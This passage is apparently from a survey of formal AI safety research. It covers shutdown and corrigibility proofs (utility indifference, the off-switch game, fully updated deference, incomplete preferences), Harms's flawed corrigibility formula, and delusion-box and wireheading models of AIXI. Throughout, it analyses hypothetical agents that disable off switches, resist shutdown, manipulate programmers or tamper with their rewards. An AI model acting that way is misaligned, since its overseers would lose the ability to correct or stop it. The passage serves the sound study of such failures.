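A simpler method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies this to Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts the value of each action and takes the one with the highest predicted value. An earlier attempt to prove that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. Random exploration makes those assumptions unnecessary, but the agent then comes only within a margin of the optimum that depends on how often it explores.

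Another suggestion is a learning phase, in which human operators override the agent's choices and make it try other actions before it acts alone. This works against the dogmatic prior as Leike and Hutter wrote it. If the operators press the right button once and the agent still gets a reward afterwards, $\nu$ is refuted and its share falls to zero. But someone could just as easily write an environment that punishes departures from $\pi$ only after the first million cycles. If the learning phase ends before then, it provides no evidence against this environment, and the calculation with 0.909 and 0.091 applies unchanged once the agent acts alone.

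Even with a learning phase, the operators would still have to choose a prior reasonable enough for a limited amount of training to correct its remaining faults. Sensible caution and dogmatic fear can also produce the same behaviour. Whether an agent should test a button that might destroy the world depends on how likely the button actually is to do so, and a fixed rate of exploration cannot settle the question.

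### What an approximation keeps

A defender might hope that these troubles belong to the ideal and would disappear in a practical version. Approximation is easy in one sense. Leike and Hutter show that computable policies can get as close as one likes to AIXI's intelligence score. One only has to store AIXI's first $k$ responses to every possible history in a table and let the agent do anything at all afterwards. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the rewards after the first 44 cycles make up less than 1 percent of the total. So an agent with a table covering 44 cycles comes within 0.01 of AIXI's score, even if it behaves disastrously from the 45th cycle on. (Somebody would still have to fill in the table, which requires knowing what AIXI would do.)

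Neth and Sterkenburg both discuss a similar problem for prediction with the Solomonoff prior. Its defenders say that predictions based on different universal machines eventually converge, if critics call the choice of machine arbitrary, and that the prior can be approximated, if critics point out that nobody can compute it. They can't use both replies together, because two computable approximations may disagree forever.

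A small example shows how this can happen. The first predictor always assigns a probability of 0.5 to the next bit being zero. The second initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that the data are an endless string of zeros or that they are tosses of a fair coin. If the data are all zeros, then after ten of them the second predictor gives the next zero a probability of about 0.9995, while the first still gives it 0.5. The gap grows with each further zero. Sterkenburg observes that any computable method can count as an approximation of the ideal, so both predictors can, since both are computable.

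Requiring all acceptable approximations to agree in the long run would mean deciding in advance which patterns to ignore, because every computable predictor fails on some computable pattern. The Solomonoff prior was supposed to make that decision unnecessary. One could instead treat the approximation as a tool for estimating one's true, uncomputable probabilities, but it is doubtful that a physical machine can have such probabilities in any sense that affects what it does.

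Sterkenburg identifies a further loss from having to stop at some estimate of the ideal prediction, when each new estimate may be worse than the last. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor without the ideal's guarantee. If no computable rule could decide, the ideal was never attainable. He concludes that studying the particular assumptions built into a learning method would be more useful than aiming for universality.

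AIXI's defenders are in a weaker position than Neth's opponents because they cannot appeal to convergence, the first of the two answers, even before AIXI is approximated. Uncomputable predictors on different machines will almost surely come to agree about a computable source, but two versions of AIXI may choose different actions forever, since each sees only the evidence that its own actions produce.

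## Proofs about shutdown: utility indifference and the off-switch game

An agent with a bad prior may never find out that it is making a mistake, so its builders would want to be able to switch it off. But an agent that maximizes reward has a reason to stop them whenever it expects more reward from continuing. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction, and listed the minimum that this requires:

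1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

They did not want to achieve this by penalizing bad behaviour. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers but is penalized for deception has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it burning bread.

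They studied a simplified version of the problem with a single shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for the agent to maximize, that would make the agent shut down when the button was pressed but neither prevent nor cause a press. The agent should also build only agents that obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

### Why a fixed value for shutdown fails

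The obvious design uses the normal utility function, $U_N$, until someone presses the button, then switches to a second function, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 100, shutting down is worth 0, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 50 on average. If disabling the button reduces the value of the agent's work by 1, doing so is worth 99, so the agent disables it.

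If shutting down is worth 200 instead, leaving the button alone is worth 150 and making sure it is pressed is worth 200. An agent that could not reach the button might then do something harmful to get its programmers to press it. Soares and colleagues proved that both failures occur in general when the value of shutdown is too low or too high.

A value of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the value of the work changes. For example, an agent that wins the lottery can achieve much more by staying on.

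### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong had already proposed a correction that keeps up with such changes. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard ready to blow it up at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator. Armstrong's idea was to make the explosion worth exactly as much to the AI as no explosion. Let $u$ be its original utility function and $X$ the event that sets off the explosives. In every world $\omega$ where $X$ happens, the new utility is

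$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

Among worlds with the same history up to that point, $U(E_1)$ is the average utility of those in which $X$ happens, and $U(E_0)$ is the average utility of those in which it does not. The correction replaces one average with the other, so the AI cannot gain by changing the probability of $X$. Engineers could make this change without understanding the rest of $u$.

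Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to the button. Their agent takes an action $a$, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is $U_N$ if nobody presses and $U_S + f(a)$ if somebody does, where

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

After a press, the second term cancels the average value of $U_S$, and the first puts the average value of normal operation in its place. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses:

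$$E[U;\, a] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a]$$

This meets some of the requirements. The correction does not depend on what the agent does after a press, so once the button is pressed, the agent maximizes $U_S$ and shuts down. It also won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. But the same equation implies that the agent chooses its first action exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press the button.

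### What the correction breaks

An agent that plans this way has no reason to keep the shutdown button working or to make the systems it builds obey the button. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy construction machines, and software that ignores the button is very slightly quicker to write. The agent would then write software that ignores the button. The example is invented, but the pattern follows from the theorem.

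| Software | $U_N$ with no press | $U_S$ after a press | Correction $f$ | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the machines after a press | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the button | 100.01 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,100.01 | 100.01 |

If somebody presses the button and the machines keep going, $U_S$ falls by a million, but the correction adds the million back. The agent therefore chooses the unsafe software to gain 0.01. Soares and colleagues proved that it makes this choice no matter how small the gain or how large the damage.

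In their other counterexample, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm does not affect the coin.

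A more powerful agent could take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever they failed. If it could not reach the shutdown button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad news so that the programmers would press the button. If it expected them to press the button after news it considered good, it would have a reason to change the programmers.

Armstrong had recommended attaching the correction to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant. But the agent can make a button press depend on other things, as it does with the mechanical arm.

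The proofs establish that this formula has both of these specific failures. Soares and colleagues noted that a newer version of Armstrong's method avoided the problem with the machines, though it still led to bad gambles. They thought the problem with the coin might be fixed by having the agent ask what would happen if nobody pressed the button, rather than what is probably true given that nobody has.

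They were less hopeful about the machines, because compensating the agent for its losses is central to the method. They also found that their own requirements conflict, because an agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary maximizer until somebody presses the button can't use any resources to make sure the button works.

### The off-switch game

A group at Berkeley that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its switch. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, $U$, it does not know. The robot wants $U$ to be high. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action if $U$ is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. The robot's gain from deferring, compared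 with the better of its other two options, is

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

For example, suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, because the human stops the action when it would do harm.

The gain is 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is very confident that the action is good.

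The robot has this incentive because it learns something about $U$ from the human's decision. If lightning instead switched the robot off at random 40 percent of the time, waiting would be worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, less than acting at once.

The human therefore has to be fairly reliable. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, deferring in the example is worth $6 - 10\varepsilon$, so the robot defers only if $\varepsilon$ is below 40 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to arbitrary beliefs and other patterns of human error.

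Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value for the human, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### A robot that doubts the answer

The 40 percent margin is generous because the robot in the example starts out so unsure. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers Rob, an AI assistant that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth $0.9 \times 45 = 40.5$, so the gain from deferring is only half a unit. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability $\varepsilon$, the value of asking becomes

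$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

This drops below 40 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 percent. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying to him or deceiving herself. If Rob were more confident about the hotel, a lower error rate would be enough.

Rob would still be willing to hear what Alice thinks. The statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. But deferring to Alice also means giving up the option of ignoring her answer, which Good's theorem does not cover. Neth adds that the theorem's assumptions may also fail. An agent can have a reason to refuse free information if it gives special weight to the worst case, or if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

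A natural defence is that Rob should not always defer. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that when humans are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every order. Neth accepts that Rob's choice looks reasonable if Rob started with reasonable beliefs. But the off-switch game was attractive because nobody would have to specify the robot's goal correctly, and this defence relies on specifying its prior correctly. That seems no easier, as the dogmatic versions of AIXI suggest. A mistake in the prior is more serious when the plan's effects are permanent, as with a cure for climate change that turns the sky orange.

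### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that the robot in their game can learn about $U$ only from the human's use of the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Yudkowsky made this into a general objection, the problem of fully updated deference, described in *updated deference*.

In the example with +10 and −10, suppose the robot has learned that $U$ is +10. Its gain from deferring is then $\max(10,0) - \max(10,0) = 0$. The prospect of learning $U$ also affects the robot's choice beforehand. If the robot can disable the switch, learn $U$ without losing any utility and then choose whether to act, this plan is worth 6, the same as deferring to a perfect human. If the human makes the wrong decision 1 percent of the time, deferring is worth only 5.9, so the robot prefers to disable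 the switch.

No harm follows if $U$ really is what the human wants, but there is danger if the learning rule leads the AI to something else. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI with only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and that the other two theories are equally likely.

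Guessing between the two theories would achieve half of what is possible on average. If the AI expects people to do better than that by its own standard after switching it off, it prefers shutdown to guessing. With a thousand equally likely theories, it prefers shutdown if it expects people to achieve more than a thousandth of what is possible. But the AI can do better still by resisting shutdown, finding out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and filling the universe with whichever they prefer.

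Soares and colleagues had given an early version of this objection. An AI that maximizes everyone's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would study the question, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

The obvious repair is to make the AI believe that it can't learn any more about its goal, but *updated deference* explains why this is difficult. The AI defers only if it believes that people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If it believes that their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, it has no reason to defer and acts on a weighted average of the possible goals, like an AI whose goal was fixed from the start.

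Russell replied to the objection in 2022 by comparing a rule for learning human values to an algorithm for finding square roots, which is real progress over guessing the answer. He also maintained that an AI that started with a weak prior and updated gradually would let people switch it off in the end, for the reasons in the original paper. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is probably much simpler than a full description of human values. But he argued that if the rule leads to the wrong goal, the AI will pursue that goal and resist shutdown, even though the rule refers to humans.

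The theorem and the objection are compatible, because the theorem assumes that the robot's $U$ is the human's utility, and the objection concerns a robot for which this is false. Neither argument settles the remaining disagreement, which is over how likely designers are to get the learning rule right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats the whole result as dependent on the availability of other information.

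### A sign error in the reward function

An ordinary programming mistake can also make the robot fail to defer. In Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

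The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because even the worse of its two values is better than the safe action. In 5 percent of games, the robot is faulty, $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. No outcome gives the human more than 2, so no strategy can make the human's average result positive.

Adding a shutdown command does not help. The faulty robot treats the command as evidence about $\theta$, and it believes that continuing is worthwhile for either value of $\theta$. Carey then tried several repairs:

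- If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can get an average of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which the command is not available, a faulty robot takes it, and the game becomes a losing one again.
- If the programmers add a large reward for shutting down, correctly programmed robots shut down as well and the human gets nothing.
- A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button costs the robot a trivial amount, and fails if avoiding it brings a trivial benefit, such as spare parts.

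Milli and colleagues had suggested a test in which the robot obeys for a set period, checks whether its model predicted the orders correctly, and then acts independently only if it did. Carey answered with a robot that mistakes a good action and a bad action for the same action. It predicts every order, passes the test, and then performs the bad action forever.

These examples depend on the robot assigning zero probability to the mistake its programmers made. A robot that had considered a possible sign error might well have deferred. But to rely on this, designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning about all those possibilities is far beyond any real computer.

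### When the AI knows something the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and kept the others, including a perfectly rational human and an AI that shares the human's payoff. In their main example, the AI has a program that deletes some files. It knows whether the program is legacy or modern code, and the human knows which version of the operating system the computer has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

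| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, without saying which kind of code it has, the human's best strategy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. This gives an average of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, the average is $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. No other pair of strategies does as well, so an AI that is trying to help will sometimes bypass the human.

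Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can defer less when the human learns more or when the AI learns less, the opposite of what one might expect. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also make the AI defer less. But if either can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision.

These examples refute the idea that a helpful AI will always let a rational human decide whether to switch it off. They do not show an AI doing harm, because the human is better off when the AI acts alone. But the failure to defer matters if the designers were counting on the switch to protect them against an AI that is less helpful than they think.

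### Preferences between lives of the same length

*The shutdown problem* (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, uses three theorems to show how hard the problem is. They prove that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they have to give up something they value to do so. For example, if an agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press.

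The theorem suggests fixing the problem by building an agent that has no preference between those two outcomes. Thornley proposed giving the agent preferences only between histories of the same length. It would prefer a productive two-hour life to an idle two-hour life, but have no preference between a two-hour life and a five-hour one. Such preferences are incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. If one option were slightly improved, an indifferent agent would choose it, but this agent would still have no preference. The proposal does not require the agent to be uncertain about its goal, so Yudkowsky's objection does not apply.

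*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) criticizes this repair for making agents less useful. Thornley and others trained simple agents to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random how long the game would last. Suppose a short game contains 1 coin and a long one contains 1,000. The trained agent chooses each equally often, so it collects about 500 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would choose the long game and collect 1,000. The researchers' measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because they compared the agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. They acknowledged that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

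Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's theorem shows that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. An agent that respects people's wishes would care about having defied a request. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it finds on the street but drops it when told to. Such an agent would also treat an urgent request as evidence that something was badly wrong, as in the off-switch game.

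This reply depends on the agent having at least some respect for human wishes. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects agents to lack it must argue for that separately. In the same paper, Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about agents in unfamiliar situations. For each reward function that favours shutdown, Krakovna and Kramár construct others that fit the training equally well but favour staying on, and they assume that all of them are equally likely. Thorstad objects to this assumption because a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one.

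### Ranked goals and other recent repairs

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function, added up over time, can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain broad class. Its repair is to give the agent several reward functions in strict order, so that the task counts only after the safety rewards have ruled out forbidden actions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, with a value that does not depend on the task. (With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one.)

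A strict ranking has its own danger, which Soares and colleagues pointed out in a footnote. An agent that must preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch game works only for an AI that is already trying to maximize a human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to change any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts correction. The basic version meets every requirement except the one about building new agents, which utility indifference had also failed ten years earlier. Meeting it requires an extension. Others, such as Max Harms, have tried to write a formula for corrigibility itself.

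A more radical repair makes shutdown the AI's goal. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) argues that such an AI would work as a tripwire, because if it escaped control it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. The 2015 objection applies here too, since an agent with this goal may threaten or manipulate people to get its shutdown button pressed. The proposal's defenders reply that this problem is not so serious.

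### Which assumptions a guarantee can afford

Neth thinks anyone who tries to prove an AI safe faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, lead to interesting guarantees that may not apply to real agents, while weak assumptions apply to more agents but prove very little. Assumptions between these extremes might work, but nobody has found any that do.

Even so, criticism has been more productive here than it was for CEV, because a theorem has explicit conditions. Critics of the off-switch game could drop its conditions one at a time and calculate what changed, which also helped other researchers see where to look for a repair. But a repair usually addresses one known failure, and its proof gives little protection against failures that its author did not model.

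Carey suggested that the programmers write a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that could override the rest of the system even if its reward function, prior and list of actions were all wrong. But the rest of the system would still need a reason not to remove the module, which brings back the original problem.

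## Small worked models and simulations

A toy model is a deliberately small instance of a proposal that someone can work through by hand or simulate. In 2025 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, used one to find a problem with a minus sign that he had deliberately put in a formula. The problem was worse than the one in Carey's example, where a robot ignored its off switch because somebody had typed a plus sign instead of a minus.

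### A formula for human power

*0. CAST* (2024) introduces a series of posts in which Harms proposed building an AI whose only goal is corrigibility (CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target"). Other designs add corrigibility to an AI that has other goals, and those goals give it a reason to resist correction. Harms also tried to write corrigibility as a formula. The AI's score was the power it gave the person it served, multiplied by a factor that fell if the AI changed that person's values.

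Let $v$ and $v'$ be two independent draws from a fixed distribution $Q$ over possible sets of human values, which favours simple ones. Let $v(d)$ be how good the outcome $d$ is according to $v$. If we assume that a person's action reveals exactly which values it expresses, and that the AI fully controls the outcome, the formula for power becomes

$$\text{power} = E_{v,v'\sim Q}\big[\,v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\,\big]$$

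Here $f$ is the AI's policy, which takes the person's real values and the values their action expresses, in that order, and gives an outcome. In the first term, a person whose real values are $v'$ acts on $v$ instead, as if by mistake. The second term is a baseline in which the same person acts on $v'$. The formula scores both outcomes by $v$. Harms wanted it to reward an AI for responding to what people do, not for reading their minds.

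He illustrated the idea with a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite 90 percent of the time. If her servants bring the right dish 70 percent of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. The baseline is 13.3, the average value of the three dishes, so her power is about 31. If the servants never make a mistake, her power rises to about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her favourite dish from her body language, she has no power, although she gets pizza every time.

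These results fit the ordinary idea of power, and Harms thought his measure solved a simple version of the shutdown problem better than any other solution he had seen. But he warned that it almost certainly did not capture what he meant by corrigibility. When he extended the measure to many rounds, for example, he saw that the AI might refuse to shut down because the person's future selves would lose a powerful servant.

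### A policy that ruins everything

Suppose an AI compares the person's real values with the values that the action expresses. If they differ, the AI does what the action calls for. If they match, it makes the world as bad as it can according to as many sets of values as possible. They always match in the baseline, so this policy makes the baseline terrible, and subtracting it produces a high score.

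In a small example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two possible sets of values, and they are equally likely. An outcome that serves one set scores 1 under that set and 0 under the other, and ruin scores −10 under both.

| Policy | $v$ and $v'$ are the same | $v$ and $v'$ differ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the action | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruin everything on a match | −10 − (−10) = 0 | 1 − (−10) = 11 | 5.5 |

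The ruinous policy scores eleven times as much as the obedient one. If ruin is worth −1,000 instead of −10, the ruinous policy's score rises to 500.5, so the formula gives higher scores for greater damage. Real people's actions usually express their values, so the AI would nearly always choose ruin. Harms expected such an AI to make itself incorrigible and turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage, and perhaps to torture people.

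In 2024 he had reasoned that the AI could not exploit the baseline. In the baseline the AI receives only $v'$, so it can't work against $v$ in particular, and if it disobeyed the action there, it would risk disobeying in the term before the minus sign too. This reasoning holds for a policy that uses only the action, but a policy that uses both inputs can distinguish the two situations.

The queen example could not have revealed this, because her servants looked either at her orders or at her body language, and never compared them. Suppose the menu also included a poison worth −100 to everybody. Servants who poisoned the queen whenever her order matched the favourite dish they read from her body language would score about 102, well above the 57 for perfect servants. The formula looked sensible in a model that contained no policy able to exploit it. Success in a small model is therefore weak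 evidence, because the model's author chooses which policies it contains.

Harms published the formula in June 2024 and reported the flaw in November 2025. None of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed it, though he thought that few had examined the mathematics closely. He found it while thinking about a toy problem that another forum member had asked him to work through. He had come close to it in 2024, when he noted that an AI might raise its score by making worlds that suit one set of values look bad according to the others, and wrote that this probably needed more thought.

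Meanwhile, the formula had begun to influence training plans. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) cited Harms's earlier work and proposed rewarding models according to a formal measure of corrigibility. Apparently nobody tried this. Harms told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work on his approach had followed.

### Attempts to patch the formula

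Harms considered fixing the model by either deleting the baseline or changing it so that the person's real values come from a third independent draw and no longer automatically match the action. A reader later suggested halving the baseline instead.

We can test all three in the small example by adding a spiteful policy, which gives people what they ask for in a way that is terrible by the other set of values. The outcome scores 1 by the values that the action expresses and −10 by the other set.

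| Formula | Obedient | Ruinous | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Baseline deleted | 1 | −4.5 | 1 |
| Third draw of values | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| Baseline halved | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |

All three repairs make obedience better than ruin in this example. But with the third draw or the halved baseline, the AI still gains by hurting everyone whose values differ from those it is serving, which is close to the worry Harms set aside in 2024. Deleting the baseline removes the reward for damage, but Harms saw a different danger in that version. When a person's instructions are ambiguous, the AI would tend to do whatever suits the most common simple values. Most goals are easier to achieve with more power, so the AI might gather power until the person's wishes became clear.

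He discarded the formula except as a cautionary tale, and added a note to *0. CAST* that his formalism had "failed catastrophically". He still thought corrigibility was the right goal, but recommended more caution about any formula with a minus sign in front of human values.

This is a very clear case of an exposed flaw, because the author identified a specific failure and withdrew the proposal. The result is not weakened by using two sets of values far simpler than anyone's real values, because the claim that an AI with the highest score will be corrigible is general, and a single counterexample refutes it. The argument about matching inputs also works for any number of value sets.

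This failure may not affect every AI designed to increase human power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that tries to maximize a measure of the power of all the people around it. The robot makes assumptions about how rational people are and what they expect of each other, but it neither knows nor forms beliefs about their actual goals. It therefore could not make the comparison that the ruinous policy depends on, which is a reason to expect it to avoid this failure, but not others.

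### The delusion box

An older toy model concerns the dispute over whether AIXI would seize control of its rewards. According to the online article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI could do this, and so would not learn what its users were trying to teach it. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modeled this kind of argument by placing an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the world and the agent's senses. In each cycle the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box. The box runs the program on the world's output, and the agent observes only the result.

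They considered four ideal agents that share AIXI's way of planning but want different things:

- A reinforcement learner, such as AIXI, wants reward. It programs the box to show the maximum reward in every cycle.
- A goal-seeker wants to observe that it has achieved some goal, the sooner the better. It programs the box to show it those observations.
- A prediction-seeker wants to predict its next observation correctly, so it has the box show it something monotonous.
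- A knowledge-seeker wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. The box would hide the world, which is the most complex thing it could learn about, so it avoids using the box consistently.

The argument about the reinforcement learner is a short calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least $p$, because it yields the full reward if the box exists. Ignoring it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, because without a box the agent can't do better than 1. The agent therefore uses the box by the time that

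$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent switches to the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work brings 0.9, the agent may wait until it is 91 percent sure.

The goal-seeker can be tempted much sooner because its reward halves with every cycle of delay. If the box can show it success in 3 cycles and honest work would take 10, a probability above 1/128 is enough to tempt it.

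In a second version of the model, the agent's own code is part of the world and the world can change it, so using the box can put that code at risk. Ring and Orseau considered a case where the only alternative to the agent's code is a simpleton that always receives zero reward. The best reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. It can falsify its reward and still see everything else, so it can watch for threats. Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers have to replace what they see, so they cannot see danger. A goal-seeker might first try to make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

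Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they had not proved all of them rigorously. They also assumed that the agent had already explored until it was confident enough that the box existed. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never explore that much. The model therefore supports Yudkowsky's view of what AIXI would do once it knew about a way to control its rewards, but it doesn't establish that every version of AIXI would find one.

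The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed repairing this by calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. An agent that wants a clean room would then gain nothing from falsifying its observations, because its model would still contain the dirt. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will have simpler problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself. The repair also requires someone to define the goal in terms of the agent's model, which is the same difficulty MIRI had raised with its diamond-making machine.

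### AIXI on a ten-by-ten grid

Ring and Orseau did their analysis on paper. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2016) describes software that runs small approximations of AIXI and its variants in a web browser. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) presents its experiments as the only ones on those variants. Theorists had previously studied only how the variants behave in the very long run.

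In most of the experiments in the thesis, an agent starts in the corner of a 10-by-10 maze and looks for a tile that gives a reward of 100 three times out of four. Each step subtracts 1 from its total reward. A run usually lasts 200 cycles, and Aslanides averaged the results over 50 runs.

One experiment shows a weakness in the knowledge-seeking agent that Ring and Orseau had recommended. Aslanides put a source of random symbols next to the agent's starting position in a maze. If the source has 1,024 equally likely symbols, each has a probability of 1/1,024, so every observation carries 10 bits of surprise, however long the agent watches. Two agents that seek improbable observations, one of them with the same form of utility as Ring and Orseau's, stopped exploring and watched the noise. A third agent, which values only observations that change its beliefs, ignored the noise and explored the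 maze.

Ring and Orseau had modelled the world as a deterministic program, and in such a world an agent that seeks improbable observations does learn. The weakness appears when the world contains real randomness. Aslanides already knew this from the theory and designed the maze to demonstrate it.

Another run resembles the delusion box. The maze contains a tile that changes the agent so that everything it perceives brings the maximum reward. The agent first searches normally for the reward tile. As soon as the self-modification tile is within the six steps it can plan ahead, it gives up the search and goes straight to that tile, and afterwards it has no reason to do anything useful. This is what Ring and Orseau's argument predicts. But the programmer had put the tile in the maze, and the agent evidently had a model of what it would do, so the run could not show whether an agent would discover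 a way of tampering with its rewards that nobody had built for it.

AIXI considers every computable environment, but the simulated agents that approximated it typically considered between 5 and 100. In one standard set-up, each hypothesis specifies only which tile gives the reward. No such hypothesis contains a civilization that might manipulate the agent, so these experiments can't test the malign prior argument.

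The agents also planned only a few steps ahead. Aslanides usually gave each step's reward 0.99 times the weight of the previous step's, so a six-step plan covers less than 6 percent of the total weight over an endless future. Covering 99 percent would take about 460 steps. Even with six steps, the agents could only estimate each plan's value from a few hundred random simulations.

It is therefore hard to identify the cause when a simulated agent does badly. On one version of the maze, the agent that sought reward collected significantly less of it than two agents that sought only improbable observations. Aslanides had no good hypothesis for why. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling, a proposed fix for AIXI's lack of exploration, never found the reward tile within the first 50 cycles. This is consistent with the theorem that Thompson sampling eventually does well, because the theorem concerns unlimited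 time. The theorem also requires the agent to follow each hypothesis for a period that depends on how much it values the future, but the software used the short planning limit instead.

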